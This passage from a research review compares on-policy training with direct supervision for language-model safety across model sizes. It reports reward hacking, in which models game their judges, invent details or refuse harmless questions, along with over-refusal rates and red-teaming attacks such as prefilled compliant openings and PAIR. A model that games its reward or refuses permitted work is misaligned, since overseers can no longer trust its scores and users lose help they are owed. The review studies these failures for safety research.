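He and colleagues do see signs of exploitation at higher KL divergence, where the online policies gave the human-preferred answer the larger increase in probability less than half of the time. But Tang and colleagues' online policies also scored below 50% on a similar measure, and they still won more comparisons than the offline policies, which scored 60% to 70%. An online policy trains on its own answers, so it may rank answers from other sources badly without writing bad ones. Low accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore poor evidence of reward hacking unless the policy's own answers also get worse.

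### Reward hacking from 2 to 32 billion parameters

The best recent evidence on safety questions comes from models that read images as well as text. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, using the same automatic rewards at every size. One reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. Another also compared the output's keywords with a reference answer. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, then judged whether each answer showed reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless question or inventing details of the image.

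| Policy size | Hacking, form-only reward (%) | Hacking, answer-aware reward (%) | Answers worse than SFT, answer-aware reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 40.0 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 35.3 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 41.7 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 26.4 |

Larger policies hacked both rewards less often. With the form-only reward, nearly all of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters, and going from 8 to 32 billion lowered the hacking rate by less than one percentage point. Using the better reward reduced hacking more than an eightfold increase in size did, since the 4-billion-parameter model trained with it had a lower hacking rate than the 32-billion-parameter model trained with the form-only reward.

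Every policy began from an SFT model, which makes the comparison with SFT especially useful. With the form-only reward, on-policy training made answers worse on average at all four sizes. Even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of answers were worse than those of the SFT model. With the answer-aware reward, the average change was positive at all four sizes, though it was almost zero at 8 billion. Whether on-policy training improved on SFT on average therefore depended on the reward, and the direction of the change stayed the same across a sixteenfold range of sizes. Even in the best case in the table, a quarter of the answers got worse despite the average improvement.

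Yao and colleagues found lower hacking rates in larger models, while Gao and colleagues found equal over-optimization at two sizes, a difference that may be explained by how they compared policies. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points, and noticed that the larger one moved less in the same number of steps. Yao and colleagues compared policies after training without matching the distance, so their larger models may seem more resistant to hacking partly because they had moved less.

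The effect of model size also depended on the on-policy algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Between 2 and 8 billion parameters, GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53%. The rate for RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, stayed at 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping limits, fell from 67% on the smallest model, well above GRPO's, to 46% on the largest, the lowest of the three. The choice of on-policy algorithm could therefore determine whether an experiment finds a strong effect of size or almost none.

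### If policy and judge grow together

A larger judge usually helps. When Raychev and colleagues replaced a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with one of 14 billion, the rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy (averaged over its five best checkpoints) rose from 1,467 to 1,630. With PPO sampling four answers per prompt, Hou and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter policy gained 2.8 points on their three reasoning tests with a judge of its own size and 4.5 with a judge of 32 billion. The extra 1.7 points is sizeable compared with the 2.5 points by which the gain shrank as their policies grew.

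A larger judge isn't guaranteed to help safety training. Hou and colleagues got better results with the smaller judge on AlignBench, which measures general preferences in conversation. They suggest that the larger judge had fitted noise in the human comparisons. Among Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Judging refusals is also largely a matter of preference, so a safety judge could easily have the same problem.

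In a fit to Raychev and colleagues' answer-only runs, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 Elo points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. Adding these gives a rough estimate of 312 points for doubling both. But they varied the policy only with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and the judge only with a 4-billion-parameter policy, so the sum assumes that the gain from enlarging one doesn't depend on the size of the other. As Gao and colleagues point out, Anthropic's early RLHF experiments did increase both together, with models of up to 52 billion parameters.

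A fixed judge can hide the size at which on-policy training becomes better than direct supervision. Suppose the two methods work equally well for a small policy, but on-policy training would work better for a larger policy with a suitably larger judge. With the old judge, the larger policy's on-policy gains may stop early while direct supervision keeps improving with model size. The experiment would then favour direct supervision at the larger size, which would mislead a developer who has a better judge. Tang and colleagues expect this kind of distortion and think a larger proxy judge would raise the peak of online training and widen its lead.

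The same design can also create a crossover that would disappear with another judge. The gain from using a larger policy differed considerably between the thinking and answer-only judges, so the choice of judge could change the result of a comparison with direct supervision. Training length can have the same effect. With the thinking judge, stopping every run at step 130 would catch the 8-billion-parameter policy at its best and the smallest policies long before their peak. By step 460, the smallest policies would be at their best and the 8-billion-parameter policy long past its peak. If direct supervision falls somewhere between these results, stopping early could make on-policy training look suited to large models, while stopping late could make it look suited to small ones.

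Haldar and colleagues used one judge and reported one result per run, so their results are open to both distortions. Training each policy against both a small and a large judge, with a direct-supervision run at each policy size, would separate the effect of the policy from that of the judge. The researchers would also need to report both the last checkpoint and the best one, and choose the best with a judge not used in training.

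## When the model learns from its own corrected answers

On-policy self-distillation uses no reward model, so a larger policy has no score to exploit. It also doesn't need a group of sampled answers to contain a good one. Even a model that writes only harmful answers gets a correction at every token, provided that a copy of it behaves better when given some extra text. Model size should therefore matter mainly through its effect on how well that copy behaves.

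On science questions, larger models gained more from self-distillation than from SFT, which fits Haldar and colleagues' suggestion, but in the main safety comparison, the smallest models gained most. Much of this conflict comes from differences in who wrote the answers for the direct method.

### How the copy corrects the student

The model being trained, or student, answers the bare prompt $x$. A copy that also reads extra text $c$ re-scores each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's. The loss adds up the differences along the student's answer:

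$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

The student's input never includes $c$, so the student has to learn to behave as if the extra text were there. Fu and colleagues average this divergence with its reverse.

If the student gives a token probability $p$ and the copy gives it $q$, the gradient of this loss on the token's score is $p-q$. Suppose the student opens its answer to the credit card prompt with "Sure" 90% of the time and the copy does 10% of the time. The gradient for "Sure" is then 0.8, so training lowers its score. Later in the answer, the student might give a token 98% and the copy 97%, and the gradient is only 0.01.

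SFT on answers the copy wrote gives the same push on average, because the copy produces each token with probability $q$. It is noisier because it uses one sampled token instead of the copy's whole distribution. More importantly, it trains the student on the copy's answers, which mostly open with a refusal when the prompt is harmful, so the student rarely practises recovering from a compliant opening.

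### Larger models gained more on science questions and programming

The best case for a size effect comes from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). The extra text is an example answer to the same question. Adding it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a test of choosing the right software tool from 42% to 100%. The researchers expected larger models to make better copies because they learn more from examples in their prompts.

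To test this, they compared self-distillation with SFT on chemistry questions, using Qwen2.5 models. Self-distillation trailed SFT at 3 billion parameters but led by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. This crossover is in the direction Haldar and colleagues suggested, and in the same model family.

The result still comes from a single multiple-choice task, and GPT-4o wrote the SFT answers. Self-distillation used those answers only as examples for the copy, so the two methods differ both in who wrote the training text and in whether training was on-policy. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these factors in a test on the tool-use task, where they trained students on fixed answers written by the copy, once with SFT and once by matching the copy's probabilities. Both versions beat ordinary SFT but did worse than on-policy self-distillation, so training on the student's own answers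 did help at that size. Repeating the test at 3 and 14 billion parameters would show whether this benefit grows with size or whether the copy accounts for the size effect.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for programming. Their copy of the model sees feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message, or a correct solution from the same group of attempts. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. The lead was slight on smaller Qwen3 models, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B the method fell behind GRPO. Both methods are on-policy, so these comparisons don't test direct supervision. The researchers tried SFT on the copy's successful solutions only at 8 billion parameters, where it reached 42.7%.

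They also combined the two on-policy signals by adding GRPO's advantages to the copy's corrections. This clearly helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model, whose copy was less reliable, and slightly hurt the 8-billion one. Reward-based exploration was thus more useful to the small model, which is almost the reverse of what Haldar and colleagues suggested, although in this case a program, not a learned reward model, scored the answers.

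### On safety, the smallest models gained most

OPSA, the safety method of Fu and colleagues, instructs the copy to refuse harmful prompts and help with harmless ones. Its main competitor is ThinkSafe, the supervised method that Lee and colleagues found safer than GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B. ThinkSafe also starts from a copy with extra instructions, but it collects the answers before training. It adds an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, and a classifier called Llama-Guard discards any answers that are still unsafe. The model answers harmless prompts without extra instructions. ThinkSafe then uses SFT to train the model on all the remaining answers.

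A third method used SafeChain, a dataset whose answers come from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. All three methods used SafeChain's prompts and trained every parameter for three epochs at the same learning rate. The safety score below is 100 minus the average of three harmful-answer rates and two over-refusal rates.

| Model | Before training | SFT on SafeChain answers | ThinkSafe | OPSA | OPSA minus ThinkSafe |
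|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.78 | 71.00 | 82.69 | 88.18 | +5.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.42 | 75.18 | 89.85 | 92.90 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.28 | 79.29 | 96.08 | 96.38 | +0.30 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.76 | 68.34 | 69.23 | 78.08 | +8.85 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 66.98 | 78.90 | 90.80 | 93.12 | +2.32 |

OPSA beat ThinkSafe on all five models, but its lead shrank as the models got larger in both families. This size effect went in the opposite direction from the one on science questions, and there was no crossover.

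The parts of the score are less regular. Each cell in the next table gives ThinkSafe's result followed by OPSA's.

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0 → 15.4 | 14.8 → 6.4 | 44.3 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8 → 3.9 | 4.6 → 11.9 | 67.8 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 → 1.9 | 8.1 → 6.2 | 83.3 → 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0 → 32.3 | 13.9 → 6.3 | 57.6 → 60.9 |
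| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0 → 8.8 | 8.0 → 4.1 | 71.1 → 71.8 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, 3.4 of the 5.5 points come from a single set of harmless prompts, WildBenign, on which refusals fell from 24.4% to 7.6%. OPSA had an advantage there unrelated to being on-policy. Its copy is told that a harmless prompt is safe and that it must not refuse, while ThinkSafe gets no such instruction for its harmless answers. Giving ThinkSafe the same instruction would show how much of the small model's gain comes from the instruction. On Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, there were far fewer harmful answers but more needless refusals.

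OPSA scored higher than ThinkSafe on reasoning for all five models. Its lead ranged from 0.7 points on R1-Distill-8B to 4.2 points on Qwen3-1.7B, with no clear relation to model size.

Each figure comes from one training run, and Fu and colleagues picked each method's checkpoint by its score on these same safety tests. The 0.30-point lead on Qwen3-8B is therefore effectively a tie. The leads on the two smallest models are more reliable. When they varied the amount of training data on those models, OPSA stayed ahead at all five dataset sizes. It also scored better in 46 of 48 comparisons with different mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts.

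### The small models had more left to fix

The two smallest models also started least safe, so their larger gains might have little to do with size. Five models are too few to fully separate the two explanations, but comparing some pairs helps. R1-Distill-8B and Qwen3-1.7B started within four points of each other, and OPSA's lead over ThinkSafe was 2.3 points on one and 3.1 on the other, despite a nearly fivefold difference in size. The two 8-billion-parameter models started 16 points apart, and the less safe one gained more.

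Another way to allow for this is to measure the share of ThinkSafe's remaining error that OPSA removed. On this measure, most of the size effect disappears. OPSA removed 32% of the remaining error on Qwen3-0.6B, 30% on Qwen3-1.7B, 29% on R1-Distill-1.5B and 25% on R1-Distill-8B. Only Qwen3-8B stands out, at 8%, and ThinkSafe had left it with less than four points of error.

A second team, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern in *EOPSA*. They compared ThinkSafe, OPSA and their own more selective version of self-distillation. They also included STAR-1, which is SFT on about a thousand curated answers from outside the model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model resisted, with over-refusal in brackets.

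| Model | Before training | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | OPSA | EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4 (0.2) | 88.3 (22.8) | 79.5 (2.6) | 88.7 (10.6) | 91.2 (6.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4 (1.2) | 92.8 (13.2) | 93.0 (2.8) | 96.7 (6.4) | 98.1 (6.2) |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.2 (1.4) | 92.0 (29.2) | 70.4 (4.2) | 93.4 (12.6) | 96.1 (14.6) |

OPSA led ThinkSafe by 23 points on R1-Distill-7B, 9 on Qwen3-1.7B and 4 on Qwen3-4B. The lead was largest on the largest model, which had also started out the least safe. Part of that lead came with more refusals, as OPSA turned down three times as many harmless requests as ThinkSafe on that model.

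Liu and colleagues also applied EOPSA to Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of harmful requests resisted rose from 79.6% to 99.2% on the 14B model and from 74.0% to 99.7% on the 32B model, while over-refusal rose from about 1.5% to about 7% on both. Self-distillation works at these sizes, but the paper compares the larger models only with their versions before EOPSA training, not with directly supervised ones. Even with that comparison, these tests would leave almost no room to show a difference in safety, because EOPSA already lets through less than 1% of harmful requests.

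### Who wrote the fixed answers

ThinkSafe is an unusual form of direct supervision because its answers come from the model itself. Comparing OPSA with SFT on SafeChain's external answers gives a different result. The differences below come from the safety scores Fu and colleagues report.

| Model | ThinkSafe minus SafeChain SFT | OPSA minus SafeChain SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +11.7 | +17.2 |
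| Qwen3-1.7B | +14.7 | +17.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.8 | +17.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| R1-Distill-8B | +11.9 | +14.2 |

OPSA's lead over direct training on external answers no longer shrinks as models get larger. It stays flat in the Qwen3 family, even though OPSA is close to the maximum score on the largest model, and it grows in the R1-Distill family. The effect of model size on OPSA's lead therefore depends on which direct method it is compared with, even though the on-policy runs are the same.

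The first column helps explain why. Self-written answers beat external ones by a wider margin on larger models in both families, although both methods are plain SFT. A larger model's steered copy presumably writes better answers, which benefits ThinkSafe and OPSA but not SFT on external text. This also helps reconcile the safety results with those on science questions, where SFT used answers from GPT-4o, so a better copy could help only on-policy training.

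Training on external answers could even make a model less safe. Training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain's answers raised its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 36% to 49%. However, some of ThinkSafe's advantage may come from its filter, because Llama-Guard both selected ThinkSafe's training answers and judged the results.

Training on external answers can protect a model well against harmful requests. With STAR-1, which supplies external answers, two of the three models that Liu and colleagues tested resisted more harmful requests than with ThinkSafe, and the third resisted about as many. But the models trained on STAR-1 also refused 13% to 29% of harmless requests. On R1-Distill-7B, external answers did better than self-written ones on attack success but worse on over-refusal, so comparing only one of these measures would be misleading.

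### Corrections cluster at the start of an answer

Fu and colleagues explain OPSA's advantage by looking at where the copy and the student diverge. They had the untrained Qwen3-0.6B answer 500 harmful prompts, then measured the divergence between the copy and each trained model at every token. The divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. It was largest at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and at formatting that begins a document, such as "Title". ThinkSafe reduced the divergence at several of the opening words but left much of it at the formatting. OPSA came closer to the copy at both the opening words and the formatting.

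This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OPSA's training directly reduces almost the same quantity that the analysis measures. The researchers also criticize SFT for weighting every token equally, but the gradient above shows that, apart from noise, SFT on the copy's answers changes the student only where it differs from the copy. ThinkSafe's more likely weakness is that it gives the student little practice at recovering when an answer starts badly.

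Attacks that force a bad opening provide an independent test. The attacker starts the model's reasoning with a sentence about providing clear instructions and lets the model continue. OPSA lowered the success rate of these attacks on all five models:

| Model | ThinkSafe (%) | OPSA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 14.3 | 3.6 |
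| R1-Distill-8B | 8.2 | 0.4 |

The advantage doesn't extend to every attack. PAIR uses a second model to repeatedly rewrite a request in response to the target's answers. Against PAIR, OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on the 1.5- and 1.7-billion-parameter models but worse on the other three, including both 8-billion-parameter models. On Qwen3-8B, PAIR succeeded 12.8% of the time against OPSA and 8.6% against ThinkSafe. In the R1-Distill family, the better choice switches to direct supervision on the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, though the gap there is only 2.5 points.

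Early tokens also matter because the copy is less likely to turn a harmful answer into a safe one when the student has already written more of it. Liu and colleagues found this by having the copy finish harmful answers that an untrained student had begun. EOPSA therefore starts with answers of at most 128 tokens and allows longer ones once the copy can make at least 75% of them safe. It also trains only on tokens where the copy's preferred word suggests a turn towards caution, such as "But" where the student would write "First".

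After basic self-distillation over full answers, Qwen3-1.7B resisted 83.5% of harmful requests. Limiting the length raised this to 86.1%, and selecting tokens raised it to 89.2%. Doing both raised it to 91.2% while training on about seven tokens per answer instead of 654. Most of the difference between the student and the copy therefore seems to have had little to do with safety.

This conflicts with a fix used outside safety. Shenfeld and colleagues found that students sometimes picked up phrases that made sense only for the copy, such as "Based on the text", and that leaving the first few tokens out of the loss removed these phrases. Doing the same in safety training would discard some of the most useful corrections.

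### Is the gap between student and copy a better predictor than size?

If the gains depend mainly on the teacher copy, the gap between its behaviour and the student's should predict them better than parameter count does. The teacher flip rate is one measure of that gap. Fu and colleagues had another model write 30 instructions to refuse, then trained three small models with a weak, a medium and a strong instruction. The table shows the flip rate, followed by the safety score after training on 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of harmless ones.

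| Model | Weak instruction | Medium instruction | Strong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11% → 64.2 | 71% → 81.9 | 78% → 84.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19% → 78.6 | 58% → 87.3 | 66% → 88.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9% → 61.0 | 35% → 70.5 | 54% → 73.0 |

Within each model, higher flip rates were associated with safer results. The weak instruction raised Qwen3-0.6B's score by only about four points. But stronger instructions also led to more refusals of harmless prompts. Qwen3-1.7B refused almost no harmless WildBenign prompts with the weak instruction, but refused 19% with the strong one.

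Across models, the flip rate also predicts the total improvement in the main experiment. With the strong instruction, it was highest on Qwen3-0.6B, followed by Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, and OPSA raised their scores by 28.4, 22.5 and 22.3 points respectively. ThinkSafe's improvements follow the same order, at 22.9, 19.4 and 13.5 points. A good steered copy helps both methods, so the flip rate isn't much use for choosing between them. OPSA's lead over ThinkSafe was largest on R1-Distill-1.5B, which had the lowest flip rate of the three. One possible reason is that ThinkSafe discards prompts on which the steered copy stays unsafe, so a weak copy leaves it with fewer and easier examples, whereas OPSA trains on every prompt.

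Liu and colleagues' results also show that the safety gap between the untrained student and the copy doesn't explain the choice between methods. They report that EOPSA's safety gain was 137% of the copy's advantage over the untrained student on Qwen3-1.7B and 103% on Qwen3-4B. Together with the average scores, these percentages imply that the smaller model's copy resisted about 81% of harmful requests and the larger model's about 97%. The gap was therefore about 26 or 27 points for both models, but EOPSA led ThinkSafe by 11.7 points on the smaller model and 5.0 on the larger.

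These figures also show that a student can become safer than its frozen copy. Under basic self-distillation, replacing the copy with the improved student every 100 steps raised Qwen3-1.7B's resistance from 83.5% to 91.6% but lowered its average reasoning score from 60.5 to 55.4.

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that a shrinking gap reduces the benefit of self-distillation. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, gave the copy a written solution to each problem. Self-distillation raised competition scores above the untrained model's by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion.

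The researchers cut off the student's failed answers partway and let it continue with or without the solution. At 1.7 billion parameters, the student reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. At 4 billion, the figures were 67% and 50%. The advantage of having the solution fell from 40 points to 17 as the student got better at recovering by itself.

A bigger gap wasn't always more useful, though. When Hossain and colleagues trained only on correct answers, the copy's advantage was just 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 2 at 4 billion. Yet the gains were 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points at the three sizes, so the decline with size almost disappeared. This version needs much more sampling, with eight answers to each of 64 problems per step, and it again requires the model to get some answers right.

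Their explanation is that some of the copy's advantage comes from information the student can never have. If $z$ is what the student sees and $R$ is the copy's hidden text, the best the student can do under the loss above is to match the copy's average behaviour:

$$p^\star(\cdot \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\big[q(\cdot \mid z, R)\big].$$

In mathematics, the hidden text contains a solution that the student may be unable to work out. In OPSA, it indicates only whether the prompt is harmful, which the student can often tell from the prompt itself. The student has more trouble with ambiguous requests. Suppose 80% of the training prompts that look alike to the student are harmful, and the copy refuses 95% of the time when told to refuse and 5% of the time when told to help. The best student then refuses each of these prompts 77% of the time, even if the prompt is harmless.

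A larger model may distinguish more of these prompts and so lose less. But SFT on the copy's answers would converge to the same average, so a larger model should have this advantage under direct supervision too.

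## Safety training above ten billion parameters

Neither the EOPSA runs at 14 and 32 billion parameters nor the fixed-judge experiment that reached 200 billion included directly supervised models for comparison. Most other evidence from this range comes from AI companies. In 2022, Anthropic published three sets of experiments with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Since late 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described parts of the safety training behind their commercial models but have not disclosed the models' sizes.

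None of this work shows a crossover. The 2022 experiments show one size effect favouring on-policy safety training, but only when a preference model does the scoring. The recent work doesn't vary size systematically, but it shows that direct supervision can still greatly change a capable model's behaviour, which counts against the idea that it stops working as models grow.

### Red-teaming at three sizes

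Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 crowdworkers to talk an AI assistant into saying harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts. Behind the assistant were models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions:

- a plain language model, shown one example conversation;
- a prompted model, shown 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
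- rejection sampling, in which the prompted model writes 16 answers and a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) picks the two least harmful;
- RLHF, which starts from the prompted model and trains it to raise the preference model's score.

The researchers measured each attack by the attacker's own rating of its success, from 0 to 4, and by the preference model's score for the worst reply in the conversation. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack according to the preference model's scores, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. The attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

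The disagreement matters because RLHF had trained these models to raise the preference model's score. A larger policy that had become better only at raising that score would produce the same trend. Ganguli and colleagues note that RLHF models should do well on this measure by design. Human raters, however, often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among them and the original attacker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. But random disagreement should mostly average out over the 2,300 to 3,100 attacks on each RLHF model, so a large improvement in safety would probably have shown in the attackers' ratings too.

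The preference model also grew with the policy, from 2.7 billion parameters for the smallest policy to 52 billion for the largest. All the preference models were trained on attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, whose answers presumably looked least like those of the smallest policy. Even a real improvement with policy size could therefore have come from the preference model.

Rejection sampling offers a hint about why the small RLHF models did worse. It used the same prompted model and preference model as RLHF, yet it was the hardest version to attack at every size, and RLHF matched its preference-model scores only at 52 billion parameters. Choosing two out of sixteen answers would have achieved little unless even the 2.7-billion-parameter model wrote less harmful answers fairly often, so poor coverage is unlikely to explain the weaker RLHF result. A weak preference model might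 explain it, because reinforcement learning exploits the preference model's errors much more than choosing among sixteen answers does. Rejection sampling also tended to produce evasive answers, so its greater safety probably came with some loss of helpfulness.

None of the other three versions was trained on a supplied set of safe answers, so the experiment can't show whether RLHF overtakes direct supervision as models grow. At most, it shows a size effect for RLHF compared with prompting and rejection sampling.

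### Gains and losses from RLHF as models grow

The models came from an earlier Anthropic project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). That project did include a weak form of direct supervision called context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one, in this case a prompt for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Crowdworkers compared context-distilled models with RLHF models at several sizes. The researchers call the two resulting lines "roughly parallel", meaning that RLHF's advantage was about the same at each size.

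The preference model's scores in the red-teaming experiment showed larger models gaining more from on-policy training, but people's preferences did not. The comparison between RLHF and context distillation is also unequal, because the RLHF models started from the context-distilled ones and then learned from tens of thousands of human comparisons, while context distillation used only a prompt. The parallel lines mean that the benefit of this extra stage didn't depend much on size, but they don't show how RLHF would compare with SFT or DPO on the same human data.

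Bai, Jones and colleagues also tested how much the preference model affects the results. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against a single 52-billion-parameter preference model, then repeated the runs with preference models that matched each policy in size. With the shared preference model, the reward rose roughly linearly with the distance $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ from the starting model, and the lines for different sizes were again about parallel. With matched preference models, the smaller policies eventually scored poorly when the 52-billion-parameter preference model evaluated them. Some of the apparent failure of small policies is therefore due to their small preference models. This also applies to the red-teaming experiment, which used matched preference models.

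If the lines really are parallel, a cheap run on a small model predicts an expensive one. Writing $R_S$ and $R_L$ for the rewards of the small and large policies,

$$R_L(d) \approx R_L(0) + \big[R_S(d) - R_S(0)\big].$$

If the small policy's reward rises from −1 to 2 over some distance and the large policy starts at 0, the large policy should reach about 3 at the same distance. This is the researchers' conjecture about the preference model's score, which may diverge from true quality late in training. It implies that larger policies gain as much reward from on-policy training as smaller ones, whereas Gao and colleagues, using a much smaller judge, found that the larger policy gained less.

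Size had a clearer effect on general ability. RLHF lowered small models' average score on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense, a loss the paper calls an alignment tax. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, RLHF raised the average when the prompt contained no worked examples and left it unchanged when the prompt contained a few. RLHF also lowered the programming scores of small code models and raised those of large ones.

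The effect of RLHF changes sign with model size, but the comparison is only between models with RLHF and the same models without it. SFT or DPO might have reduced the small models' performance just as much. Haldar and colleagues' smaller GRPO model may have suffered a similar loss when it almost stopped following instructions, which did not happen with the direct methods.

The tax may have causes besides limited capacity. Nearly all the human feedback concerned answers written by 52-billion-parameter models, which the researchers suggest may have favoured RLHF at that size. Training was also less stable for smaller models. On some benchmarks, listing the possible answers in the prompt exaggerated the contrast because it tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The paper still warns that safety work on small models alone "could lead to erroneous conclusions if naively extrapolated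 to larger models".

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Current models with a few billion parameters have had far more pretraining than the small models of 2022, so there is little reason to expect 13 billion parameters to still be the size at which the alignment tax disappears.

### Constitutional AI put direct supervision first

Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al.) trained models in two stages, using a short list of written principles instead of human labels for harmfulness. In the supervised stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, usually by complying. It then criticizes its answer using one of 16 principles and rewrites it, repeating this several times. SFT then trains a second model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

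In the second stage, the supervised model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another language model picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a preference model. Reinforcement learning against that preference model then trains the supervised model further.

The researchers used the supervised stage mainly "to reduce the need for exploration" and shorten the second stage. They did not assume that the largest model would explore well on its own. Direct supervision thus served the same purpose in models of up to 52 billion parameters as in Clay and colleagues' film-quotation experiment.

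Crowdworkers found the models trained with constitutional reinforcement learning considerably more harmless than the supervised ones, so adding on-policy training helped. Every constitutional reinforcement learning run started from the supervised model, though, so it is unclear how well reinforcement learning would have worked without the supervised stage. The closest comparison of the two kinds of training involves a different model, which was trained with RLHF on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It started from a pretrained model with no supervised stage, and it was more helpful and more harmless than the supervised constitutional model. But this advantage may have come from its human harmlessness labels, which the supervised model lacked.

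A larger model supplies better answers for direct supervision and better judgments for on-policy training. Criticizing an answer before rewriting it made small models' rewrites more harmless but made little difference to large models, which could rewrite well without that step. More capable models were better at identifying harmful answers, and reasoning step by step before choosing helped the larger ones most. If one of these stages became more valuable with size, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was the model being trained, the one writing the answers or the one judging them.

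Large policies could still over-optimize. With too much reinforcement learning, the constitutional models became overly harsh or ended replies to most harmful prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Their developers reduced the problem by rewriting some principles, averaging the judge's scores over all 16, and making those scores less extreme.

### Recent commercial models

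OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method with a similar order. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The model answers safety prompts that include the relevant part of OpenAI's safety rules, and a reward model that can also read the rules filters the results. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, including the reasoning in which the model cites the rules. Finally, it trains the model by reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

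The supervised stage closely resembles ThinkSafe. OpenAI says this stage gives the model "a strong prior for safe reasoning" and the second stage teaches it to use its reasoning more effectively. o1 resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Because this compares two finished models, it doesn't show how much direct supervision and reinforcement learning each contributed.

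In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only the SFT stage to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The team then compared the resulting models with the commercial versions, which had also gone through the remaining stages. The team had expected the two sets to differ, but they scored very similarly on harmful answers, over-refusal, ethical dilemmas and cheating on a programming task. They also behaved alike on 50,000 real user prompts.

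Google DeepMind's Gemini result is good evidence that direct supervision can account for most of a capable model's measured safety. The team didn't train a version with reinforcement learning alone, so the result isn't evidence that on-policy training would do worse. One reader of the team's post objected that Gemini's safety reinforcement learning may be weak. Another asked how much of the result came from pretraining, since the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of supervised fine-tuning. The team cautions against applying the finding to other model families.

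*Value Drifts* (2025) offers one reason why a later stage might add so little. The study tracked the opinions models expressed across training stages and found that SFT largely set them. Preference training on widely used datasets then changed them very little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. Preference training could override what SFT had taught when the pairs were built to differ more in values. A stage can therefore look unnecessary because its feedback contains little information about the behaviour in question. If late-stage safety feedback rarely distinguishes good conduct from bad, neither a bigger model nor more exploration will help much.

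### What the supplied answers contain

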